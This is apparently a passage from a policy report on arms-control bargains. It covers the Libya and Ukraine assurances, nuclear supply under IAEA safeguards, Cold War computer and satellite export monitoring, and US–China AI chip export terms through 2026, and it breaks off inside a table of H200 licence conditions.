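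American officials had assembled these promises mostly from existing commitments and had deliberately kept them from being legally binding. They also insisted on the English word "assurance", because "guarantee" suggested the kind of protection that NATO allies receive. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance".

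### What a disarmed state can count on

Early in the 2003 talks, Libya asked for a non-aggression pact, and the American and British negotiators answered that disarmament had to come first. Britain promised in a 2006 letter not to use force against Libya, but the United States never put such a promise in writing. When Gaddafi's forces fought a rebellion in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American and British aircraft joined the NATO campaign. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow the regime, while the governments involved said they were preventing a massacre.

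The 2003 bargain played little part in the American decision. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds, from memoirs by President Barack Obama and several of his advisers, that none of the senior officials Obama consulted at a crucial meeting appears to have raised it. The people who had wanted Libya to serve as a model were no longer in office.

In March 2011 North Korea described the Libyan deal as a trick to disarm a country before invading it, and Iran's supreme leader mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea. North Korea's furious reaction contributed to Trump's brief cancellation of his first summit with Kim Jong Un. It is less clear how much Libya changed either government's decisions. North Korea had tested two bombs before 2011, and Iran accepted limits in 2013 and 2015 despite what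 had happened to Gaddafi. Libya gave both governments a powerful argument for demanding more, and perhaps a sincere fear as well.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, violating its commitments under the 1994 memorandum both times, as Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) recounts. Ukraine called for the promised consultations in March 2014, but Russia did not attend. Russia's foreign minister later argued that his country had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which the memorandum's text plainly contradicts. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent large amounts of weaponry, but the memorandum required neither. Any appeal to the Security Council faced a Russian veto.

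Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Kyiv, argued before Russia's invasions that many of the missiles and warheads were nearing the end of their service lives and that Ukraine could hardly have afforded to maintain an arsenal. Keeping it would also have isolated the country from the West and perhaps provoked an early crisis with Moscow. But he also wrote that few people at the time saw a risk of a major war with Russia, an assessment that proved wrong.

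Better inspection would not have protected Libya or Ukraine, because the air campaign and the invasion were obvious without it. When a monitor certifies that a warhead has arrived, the other side can release fuel or money that day. A promise not to attack can never be certified as complete, and a disarmed state has little left to withhold if the other side breaks it. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal showed the same weakness in an economic promise. Like a final tranche, such a promise needs backing from something that continues afterwards, such as an alliance or valuable trade.

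These three cases are famous largely because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often disarmed states are attacked, or that disarming was the cause. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet warheads in the same years as Ukraine and received similar assurances, and Russia has not invaded either.

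## Nuclear technology supplied under inspection

Diplomats negotiated the Libyan and Ukrainian bargains individually. Since the 1950s, suppliers of civilian nuclear technology have also used standing rules, under which any state that accepts inspection becomes eligible to buy reactors and fuel, even if it has no weapons programme to give up.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use in other countries. The resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, reversed an American policy of near-total secrecy. Secrecy was losing its value because the Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs, but the United States could still offer access to its technology in exchange for oversight. The speech led to the creation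 of the IAEA, but the agency never became a major fuel supplier, and governments supplied most of the technology directly to one another.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a country to have a cooperation agreement with the United States before it can buy American reactors, their critical parts or fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions for these "123 agreements". Congress made the conditions much stricter in 1978. A buyer without nuclear weapons must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. It must also promise not to use American supplies for any military purpose, and obtain American consent before it resells, enriches or reprocesses them. Even with an agreement, each export needs a licence or other authorisation.

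The NPT turned this approach into a general bargain. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and every member must require safeguards on its nuclear exports to them. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. It does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular technology, though buyers often read it as a duty to supply, and governments have argued over enrichment ever since.

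### India's test and the suppliers' response

Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised both governments that it would use the reactor and heavy water peacefully, but neither government secured a right to inspect them. Indian scientists separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel, using a chemical process that the United States had largely declassified in 1955. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device.

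India called the explosion peaceful and said it had kept its word. Like the American and Soviet letters of 1933, the contracts contained a promise but did not define it precisely or appoint anyone to judge a breach. Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. He chose a discreet meeting of a few advanced suppliers over a large public conference.

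Those suppliers became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1978. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes three conditions of supply that an earlier committee had already set: a promise not to make nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and the same terms on any resale. The guidelines elaborated on these conditions and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

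A country outside the NPT could still buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one beside it. The suppliers closed this gap in 1992 by agreeing to make new sales only to states with IAEA safeguards on all their current and future nuclear activities. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the rule exempted contracts signed by 3 April 1992 and supplies essential to the safety of existing plants.

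### What inspectors count

A state's safeguards declaration covers the design of each plant as well as its nuclear material. To check the material, inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure. This is fairly easy at a light-water reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies and operators must shut the reactor down to load or remove them.

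The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It tries to do this within a month if the material is ready for weapons use and within three months if the plutonium is still in spent fuel. This is much harder at plants that process material in bulk. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason suppliers sell reactors far more readily than reprocessing plants.

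Counting declared material does not reveal a secret plant, as Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s. The Additional Protocol, finalised in 1997, therefore lets inspectors visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and seek access to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states have ratified an Additional Protocol. Neither the NPT nor section 123 requires one.

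### What a supplier can take back

If a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium made with it. A radioactive reactor is hard to remove from a country that wants to keep it, and one contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of views from Columbia University scholars, calls it unrealistic to expect a violator to comply.

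Stopping future supplies is more practical. American law requires an end to nuclear exports after a nuclear test or a serious safeguards violation, although Kerr and Nikitin note that the president can waive this requirement. A large light-water reactor needs new fuel every one to two years, and that fuel is made from enriched uranium to fit the reactor's design. A cut-off would take effect too slowly to stop a government that already had plutonium and had decided to build a bomb, but it could deter one that was still weighing a bomb against its electricity supply.

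Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's CIRUS, but by the mid-1980s about half of Taiwan's electricity came from nuclear plants that ran on American-supplied fuel. In 1988, after an informant revealed secret weapons work, the United States pressed Taiwan to shut the research reactor down, and it did. Fuel was only part of the pressure, because Taiwan also relied on American military protection. India, by contrast, could mine the natural uranium that CIRUS ran on.

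India needed foreign enriched fuel for its power station at Tarapur. When a 1978 American law stopped American shipments, France took over as supplier, followed by China and Russia. Russia sent fuel in 2001 although 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members had declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The group's guidelines are voluntary, so the other members could only object.

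Suppliers have no comparable control over knowledge. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, but Indian engineers finished a power reactor that Canada had helped to start, and they built more than a dozen others of the same basic type.

### An exemption for India

In 1998 India tested more weapons and declared itself a nuclear power. It remained outside the NPT, so the 1992 rule barred it from most foreign nuclear supplies. By 2008 a uranium shortage had cut its reactors' output to about half of capacity, which suggests that the rule had given suppliers leverage.

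That September the NSG exempted India from the rule, at the urging of the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It did not have to limit its arsenal or stop making plutonium for bombs.

Supporters argued that India would never disarm and that inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting none. But India chose which reactors to open to inspection, and once it could import fuel for those, it could save its own uranium for the rest. States that had given up the option of building nuclear weapons to obtain civilian technology could fairly complain that India got the technology and kept its weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since, although the Bush administration had promoted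 the deal partly on the prospect of such sales. Washington gained a closer relationship with a rival of China, which may have been its main purpose, but the suppliers got little arms control in return for a benefit that India badly needed.

### The Saudi agreement

The United States signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Earlier talks had stalled because the Saudi government would not accept the Additional Protocol or forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates had accepted both conditions, and American officials called its 2009 agreement the "gold standard".

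| | United Arab Emirates (2009) | India (2008) | Saudi Arabia (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | Yes, outside the NPT | None, but its leaders have said they would match an Iranian bomb |
| Inspection | All nuclear material, with the Additional Protocol | Plants that India lists as civilian, with a weaker protocol | All nuclear material, with extra inspections only where it cooperates with the United States |
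| Enrichment and reprocessing | Forbidden | India may reprocess American-supplied fuel in new, inspected plants | No advance consent; enrichment possible after a joint study |

The extra Saudi inspections come from a separate safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board must approve before the agency can carry it out. Inspectors could enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would describe each building where joint work takes place and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. But the Arms Control Association reviewed the texts and found no apparent right for inspectors to visit undeclared sites elsewhere. If a visit left a question open, the two governments would only have to consult the IAEA about resolving it.

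The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). The terms may be adequate for checking that American supplies aren't diverted, but the agency would have fewer powers to look for a secret plant than it has in most countries.

The two governments would first spend two years studying whether a Saudi enrichment plant makes commercial sense and what risks it would bring. Enriching uranium supplied under the agreement would then require written consent from both sides, with an initial limit of 5 percent. They could raise the limit to 20 percent after a second study. Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes roughly 70 percent of the work needed for bomb-grade material, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about 90 percent. A domestic plant would also weaken the leverage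 that comes from supplying fuel.

One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy collection thinks these terms give Washington an effective veto, because Saudi Arabia appears to have agreed to work only with American-approved suppliers. But that veto may expire. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study recommended against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Two side letters may settle the point, but the administration has kept them classified.

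The day after Saudi Arabia's energy minister signed the agreement, President Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords. Like the Jackson-Vanik amendment, his demand added a political condition to a benefit that the two governments had already negotiated.

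As of early December 2026, the agreement was not yet in force. Senators were preparing to vote on a resolution to block it. ETV Bharat reported that the agreement could take effect after 14 December unless both chambers of Congress stopped it, and that Trump could veto their resolution.

### Does the system spread what it controls?

The administration's best argument is that Saudi Arabia could buy reactors elsewhere. One of the Columbia scholars compares the deal with a Saudi programme supplied by China, Russia, France or South Korea, and argues that decades of American training, fuel and regulation would give Washington more influence. This argument is persuasive for reactors but weaker for enrichment, because Russia and China have not sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology despite years of nuclear cooperation. Since 2011, NSG guidelines have also made the Additional Protocol, or an approved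 substitute, a condition of such sales.

Critics of the deal include FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank that often disagrees with arms control groups (*Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards*, 2026). An exception for one ally also affects other bargains. The Emirates can ask to reopen their agreement if a neighbour gets better terms. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to accept them (*Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

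The broader criticism is that civilian supply creates the weapons capability it is meant to contain. India's first bomb and Fuhrmann's findings on civilian nuclear aid support this view. However, most countries with nuclear power have never built a weapon, and the rules have kept enrichment and reprocessing plants rare. Taken together, the evidence favours selling reactors fairly freely and fuel-making technology hardly at all, as suppliers mostly did.

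Nuclear suppliers could agree to require inspections because a few of them dominated the market and usually dealt with weaker buyers. Proposals to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for AI chips would need similar agreement among chip suppliers. They would also have to work for a buyer as strong as China. There is little nuclear precedent for that, because neither the NPT nor section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the five recognised nuclear powers to open all their nuclear material to inspection.

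The United States withheld nuclear trade from China for years. The two governments signed a 123 agreement in 1985, but Congress barred export licences until the president had certified that China would use the items peacefully and had reported on China's non-proliferation policies. President Clinton provided the certification in January 1998, three months after China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. China, a rival of the United States, had therefore made a security concession while access to American technology was at stake, although the concession covered its exports and did not limit its own arsenal.

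In 2007 the American company Westinghouse sold China four reactors and agreed to transfer much of the technology behind them. Chinese engineers later developed a larger reactor from the Westinghouse design. In 2018 the US Department of Energy sharply restricted nuclear exports to China, citing the risk of military diversion, but it could not take back the know-how Westinghouse had already transferred.

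## Computers and satellite launches supplied to rivals under monitoring

A computer that can forecast the weather can also model a warhead. During the Cold War, Western governments nevertheless sold some large computers to communist countries on condition that they could monitor how the buyers used them. The United States later tried similar terms with India and China. In the 1990s, it also used access to the satellite launch market to press Russia and China to stop exporting missile technology.

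### How CoCom released computers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 and came to include most NATO members and Japan. OTA's chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes an informal body with no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions, all of which had to be unanimous. CoCom embargoed some industrial goods, limited the quantity of others, and let members sell a third group if they monitored the end use. Most powerful computers were embargoed, so a seller needed an exception. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected only 31, including 30 that the United States objected to.

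*U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries* (NSDM 247), a US presidential directive of 1974, raised the limit for simpler approval from 8 million to 32 million bits processed per second. Officials would consider faster machines case by case, and only for "demonstrably peaceful applications." The directive kept tight restrictions on the means to design and make computers. For the most sensitive sales, governments could require the supplier's engineers to visit or work on site and to send home records of what the computer had been doing. Large computers of the period needed frequent maintenance, so the engineers had an ordinary reason to be there.

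The best-known sale involved International Computers Limited (ICL), Britain's main computer maker. ICL wanted to sell two 1906A machines, worth over £5 million, to a physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, which had the world's most powerful particle accelerator. The United States vetoed the sale in 1970 on the ground that the computers contained American parts, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls. Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed to President Nixon, who relented the next year. In return, Britain had to support tight controls on computers in CoCom's next review.

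Heath told Parliament that the contract would ensure purely peaceful use (Hansard, 1971). Members had already asked him whether Nixon wanted rights of on-site inspection, but he would not discuss it (Hansard, 1971). This secrecy makes it hard to judge how strict the terms were.

The United States got almost nothing from the Soviet Union in return for approving the computers. The Soviet Union accepted conditions on the machines but no limit on its weapons. Kissinger learned that the approval had already been decided, and in May 1971 he called in Dobrynin to announce it because he "at least wanted to get some political credit", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Dobrynin replied that the computer would have great symbolic significance.

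### What monitors could and could not see

In 1974 the American government asked a task force whether safeguards could work on an IBM system for Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. Ellsworth (1975) sent the task force's findings to the commerce secretary in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*. IBM proposed two linked computers, and the larger could process 43 million bits per second, well above CoCom's normal limit.

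The task force first looked for a way to make misuse impossible. It considered disabling floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers and which weapons design relies on. But every such change would have cost IBM too much or been easy for Soviet engineers to reverse. Designers of controls for AI chips face the same problem today. Supplying less equipment was more practical. IBM had proposed 48 disk drives, which were easy to carry to another computer and two generations ahead of any the Soviet Union was known to make. The task force recommended starting with 24 and adding more only when Intourist could demonstrate a need.

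Spare capacity was harder to control. A reservation system needs a standby computer in case the main one fails, and an outside observer would have had little chance of noticing secret work on the standby. The task force still judged that its safeguards, which included limits on training Soviet staff, could be reasonably effective against significant military diversion.

It found no safeguard against the KGB, the Soviet security service, which could use Intourist's travel records to follow foreigners and Soviet citizens while the computer did the job it had been bought for. Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, had serious doubts about approving the sale, but by 1979 OTA listed Intourist among the users of large Western computers.

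Another IBM computer helped run the Kama River truck plant, whose trucks Soviet forces used when they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The computer aided the army simply by doing its declared job. Monitors can check that a computer is doing its declared job, but this is little help if the job itself has military value.

The public record does not show whether anyone misused the Serpukhov computers. That may mean the monitoring worked, that it missed something, or that governments did not disclose what they found. It is clearer why the Soviet Union accepted the monitoring, since its own computers lagged far behind. OTA found that the Ryad series, which the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on an IBM family, appeared six to eight years after the original, and the gap was not closing.

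Moscow limited its dependence by buying little. OTA cites one estimate that the West sold the Soviet Union about $150 million worth of computers from 1972 to 1977, $44 million of that from the United States. Moscow could also turn to other sellers. When President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, in 1978, a French company eventually won the contract.

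### India's Cray

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had close ties to Moscow, though it was not an American adversary. It wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. After a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986 (Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). In October 1987 they signed one agreement on the sale and another on future computer exports (Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). Washington would not release the Cray XMP-24, so India took the less powerful XMP-14. In a reply to parliament, a minister said the XMP-14 met the country's needs (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

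*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi and remained under direct American security until 1994. The controls seem to have worked. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites a *Times of India* report that scientists were turned away when they asked to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's managers pointed to the incident as proof that safeguards could prevent misuse, while Indian newspapers saw it as American highhandedness towards a country that had paid for the machine.

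A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials spent two years arguing over how to safeguard it, and India withdrew in December 1992. By March 1993 the computer was in a Wisconsin factory, too outdated to sell to anyone else.

Meanwhile India had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that within three years the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though far behind the best Crays. This version cost $350,000, and its buyers included two research institutes in Russia. The comparison with the undelivered Cray probably overstates the Param's advantage, because many calculations cannot be divided efficiently among hundreds of processors, but India could use the Param for weapons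 work without anyone's permission.

Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated the American policy. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell them an assault rifle. His argument would be more persuasive if Washington had kept refusing to supply supercomputers. IBM installed one at the same institute in 1994 and raised its speed about fourfold in 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. The dispute over the Cray had caused a short delay and lost the United States a chance to keep monitors in Bangalore.

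### Russia and China in the 1990s

By the time CoCom closed in 1994, computers were improving too fast for fixed limits. Johnston (1998), in the *Nonproliferation Review*, notes that desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. In October 1995 President Clinton relaxed American controls, drawing on a Stanford study, *Building on the Basics* (1995). The new rules set speed limits in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Civilian buyers in a group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Israel needed no licence for computers below 7,000 MTOPS, while military and weapons-related buyers there needed one above 2,000.

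Raising the threshold for what counted as a supercomputer also removed the monitoring requirement for machines that fell below the new level. American officials had opposed supplying a Cray to a secret Israeli site that their personnel could not enter. After the change, the Cray no longer counted as a supercomputer and needed no security plan, so officials could approve it (Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*).

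The rules also relied on exporters to know who their customers were. In 1996 American companies applied to send computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, supposedly to model groundwater. Washington did not approve the requests, but the laboratories got such computers anyway. The Acronym Institute quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that the computers were "at locations precisely where we did not want them to be". Russia's atomic energy minister had announced the purchases in January 1997; inspectors did not discover them. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to illegal exports and was fined $8.5 million.

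In the same year, American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold to a civilian buyer in China had ended up at a military institute in Changsha. China let the company take it back. A whole computer is easy to recognise and return, at least when the buyer's government wants to keep buying, but the institute would still have the results of any calculations it had already run.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring an on-site check of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to these countries. China had not accepted such checks, but in June 1998 it agreed that its trade ministry would arrange some, which American officials could attend. In the law's first year, American officials checked only about a quarter of the computers it covered, and most of the unchecked ones were in China. A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that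 the lack of effective checks made it easier to divert computers to military use. Without effective checks, nobody could reliably say how common diversion was.

### The 2004 understanding on end-use visits

In April 2004 the American and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on broader procedures for end-use checks, the End-Use Visit Understanding. American officials presented it as a way to support more high-technology trade. The Chinese ministry schedules each visit and its officials go along, so the buyer has notice. A visit can confirm that a large machine is still where it should be, but it shows little about what the machine did the week before or who used it over a network.

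The arrangement also depends on China's continued consent. For more than two years before October 2022, Beijing allowed no checks. The US Commerce Department then announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a warning list called the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List, which cuts a company off from most American technology. Visits resumed, and in December Commerce removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the warning list.

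Pandemic restrictions had also made travel difficult, so the new policy may not fully explain the improvement. Still, it corrected a weakness in the original understanding, under which Beijing could refuse a visit without automatic consequences for anyone. Chinese companies that wanted American goods now had a reason to press their government to let inspectors in.

By then China no longer needed to import complete supercomputers. In November 2010 the Tianhe-1A, built by a military university in Changsha, became the world's fastest. But it ran mainly on processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, and in 2015 the United States restricted sales of such chips to the university. The United States now had leverage through the components, as it had in the Serpukhov sale.

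### Russia's rocket engines for India

In 1991 the Soviet space-trade agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that several Western governments adopted in 1987. The guidelines are strictest for rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In May 1992 the United States sanctioned both Glavkosmos and India's space agency for two years.

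Indian officials replied that such engines are poorly suited to missiles, because crews cannot keep the extremely cold fuel in a rocket that must stay ready to launch. This was a good argument about the engines, but much of the know-how for large rockets is also useful for missiles.

In July 1993, Russia changed the contract so that it would still sell finished engines but not the technology for making them, much as nuclear suppliers sell reactors more freely than enrichment plants. That September, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed the rest of the deal, in which Russia promised to follow the missile guidelines and the United States let it compete to launch up to eight commercial satellites into high orbit by the end of 2000. Russia also joined the space station project, and NASA planned to pay it $400 million for related work. These benefits suited Russia's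 space industry, which was short of cash, better than one export contract did.

India received the Russian engines and first flew one in 2001, but did not succeed with its own until January 2014. Withholding the technology probably caused much of that delay, though such engines are difficult for any country to develop. This case is the closest in this section to a successful exchange of access for restraint. Outsiders could easily count the engines Russia shipped, but they had no comparable way to confirm that its engineers had not passed on drawings or advice.

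The launch quota remained useful because Washington could raise it or hold it down. Washington tried to use this leverage when Russian organisations helped Iran with missiles later in the decade, with limited success. In 2000 Congress went further and largely barred NASA from paying Russia for space-station work unless the president certified that Moscow was acting against such exports. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA depended on Russian Soyuz capsules as the only way to carry crews to the station, so Congress made an exception in 2005 to let it keep buying seats.

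### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-made satellites. China's rockets were cheap and it wanted foreign customers, so it accepted limits on the number and price of launches, as well as rules to protect the technology. Since the satellites needed American export licences, Washington could stop the trade by refusing them, and it soon tied the licences to China's missile exports.

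| Year | China's missile exports | American response on satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Washington finds that Chinese companies have helped Pakistan obtain M-11 missile technology | Sanctions block licences |
| 1992 | China promises to follow the missile guidelines | Washington lifts the sanctions |
| 1993 | Washington finds new M-11-related transfers | New sanctions |
| 1994 | China promises not to export missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | Washington lifts the sanctions |
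| 2000 | China promises not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export controls | Washington waives sanctions for past transfers and prepares to resume licensing |
| 2001 | Washington finds that a Chinese company has supplied missile parts to Pakistan | New sanctions, and licensing stops |

China therefore made increasingly specific promises when it wanted access, and in 2002 it published its missile export controls. But Chinese companies kept supplying parts and expertise, and no inspectors checked. Washington relied on intelligence, which left it free to decide how much to acknowledge. American agencies had evidence that Pakistan had received complete M-11 missiles, but for years the Clinton administration held that the evidence fell short of what the law required for the heaviest sanctions. Those sanctions would have hurt American satellite makers as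 well as China.

The monitors whom the Defense Department sent to China guarded the satellites and attended technical meetings to make sure that American engineers did not reveal too much. They could not tell from this work whether China was keeping its missile promises. The safeguards on computer sales likewise protected against misuse of the computers but did not verify any separate limit on the buyer's weapons. A deal that offered AI chips in return for limits on AI would need monitoring of both how the chips were used and whether the recipient kept to the limits.

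Monitoring of satellite launches also failed in some cases. After some satellites moved to looser Commerce Department licences in the early 1990s, a few launches went ahead without Defense Department monitors. In February 1996, a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed near its launch site at Xichang. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover further launches. Loral led the review, with engineers from its competitor Hughes taking part, and sent the findings to the Chinese without a licence and with no government monitor supervising the exchange.

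The Cox committee concluded that American advice after this and earlier failures had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help improve China's missiles. The companies denied harming national security. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $14 million in penalties, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million the next year. The monitoring plan had covered the satellite and the launch, but Chinese engineers learned their most useful lessons from the failures.

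Congress moved satellites back under the State Department's stricter munitions rules in 1999 and required monitors at every launch in China. Washington soon stopped issuing licences for new launches, and so lost an inducement it could have kept offering in stages. European manufacturers began building satellites without American parts so that China could launch them, and the first flew in 2007. China also built satellites and sold them to other countries with the launch included.

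## Current practice: AI chips and models between the United States and China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has since relaxed some of the restrictions in exchange for money or trade concessions. No published deal has required China to limit its AI.

### From refusal to a fee

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused to grant them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, made slower versions for Chinese customers. The department tightened its limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which stayed within the new limits.

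One American chip rule offered compute in return for security commitments, but it excluded China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let close allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's, and a company could buy more by meeting security standards at its data centres. These were standing terms, like those of the nuclear suppliers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is therefore unknown how many governments would have accepted the terms.

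The administration preferred to charge for access. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from Chinese sales (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra).

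| Date | What the United States offered | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | More chips for countries between close allies and adversaries | Data-centre security and matching export controls; withdrawn in May |
| August 2025 | H20 licences for China | 15 percent of the revenue |
| November 2025 | A one-year suspension of a rule on Chinese companies' affiliates | A suspension of China's newest rare-earth controls |
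| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | 25 percent of the chips' value, and certifications from exporters |

A fee does not restrain the buyer. It also gives the seller's government a financial interest in continued sales, which makes its threat to stop them a little less believable.

### Chip rules for rare earths

China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for products such as motors and missiles. It imposed export controls on some of them in April 2025. The United States later issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklists to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. Shortly afterward, in October, China greatly widened its rare earth controls. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and the two governments suspended the Affiliates Rule and China's October expansion for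 a year.

In November 2026 the United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule for two months through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls for the same period, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange.

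The truce works much like a series of tranches. Each side suspends its rule for a short period without repealing it, so either can respond quickly if the other stops complying. Manufacturers can report whether their rare earths have arrived, so the truce does not depend on inspectors. But the two sides have disagreed about how much China should ship. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the White House was still trying in September to return shipments to "appropriate levels", a phrase that specifies no amount.

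Neither government accepted a limit on its weapons or its AI, but China got the United States to suspend a technology control by withholding something American industry needed. Negotiators of any later bargain over chips will have to take into account that each country can now hurt the other by cutting off supplies.

### What H200 buyers had to promise

The rule that put the H200 sales into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came from the Commerce Department's export-control office. Officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence, and now they would judge each application on its merits. The rule covers chips below set levels of processing power and memory speed, and it attaches these conditions:

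| Condition | Evidence | Where someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as the application states | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | United States |
| China gets no more than half as much of a product's computing power as American customers have bought | Sales records | United States |
| American orders suffer no delay | The exporter's certification and supply data | United States and the factories that make the chips |
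| No military, intelligence or weapons use | The exporter's certification | China |
| The buyer keeps forbidden users from renting the chips remotely | A description of its screening and a list of remote users in China and seven other places | China |
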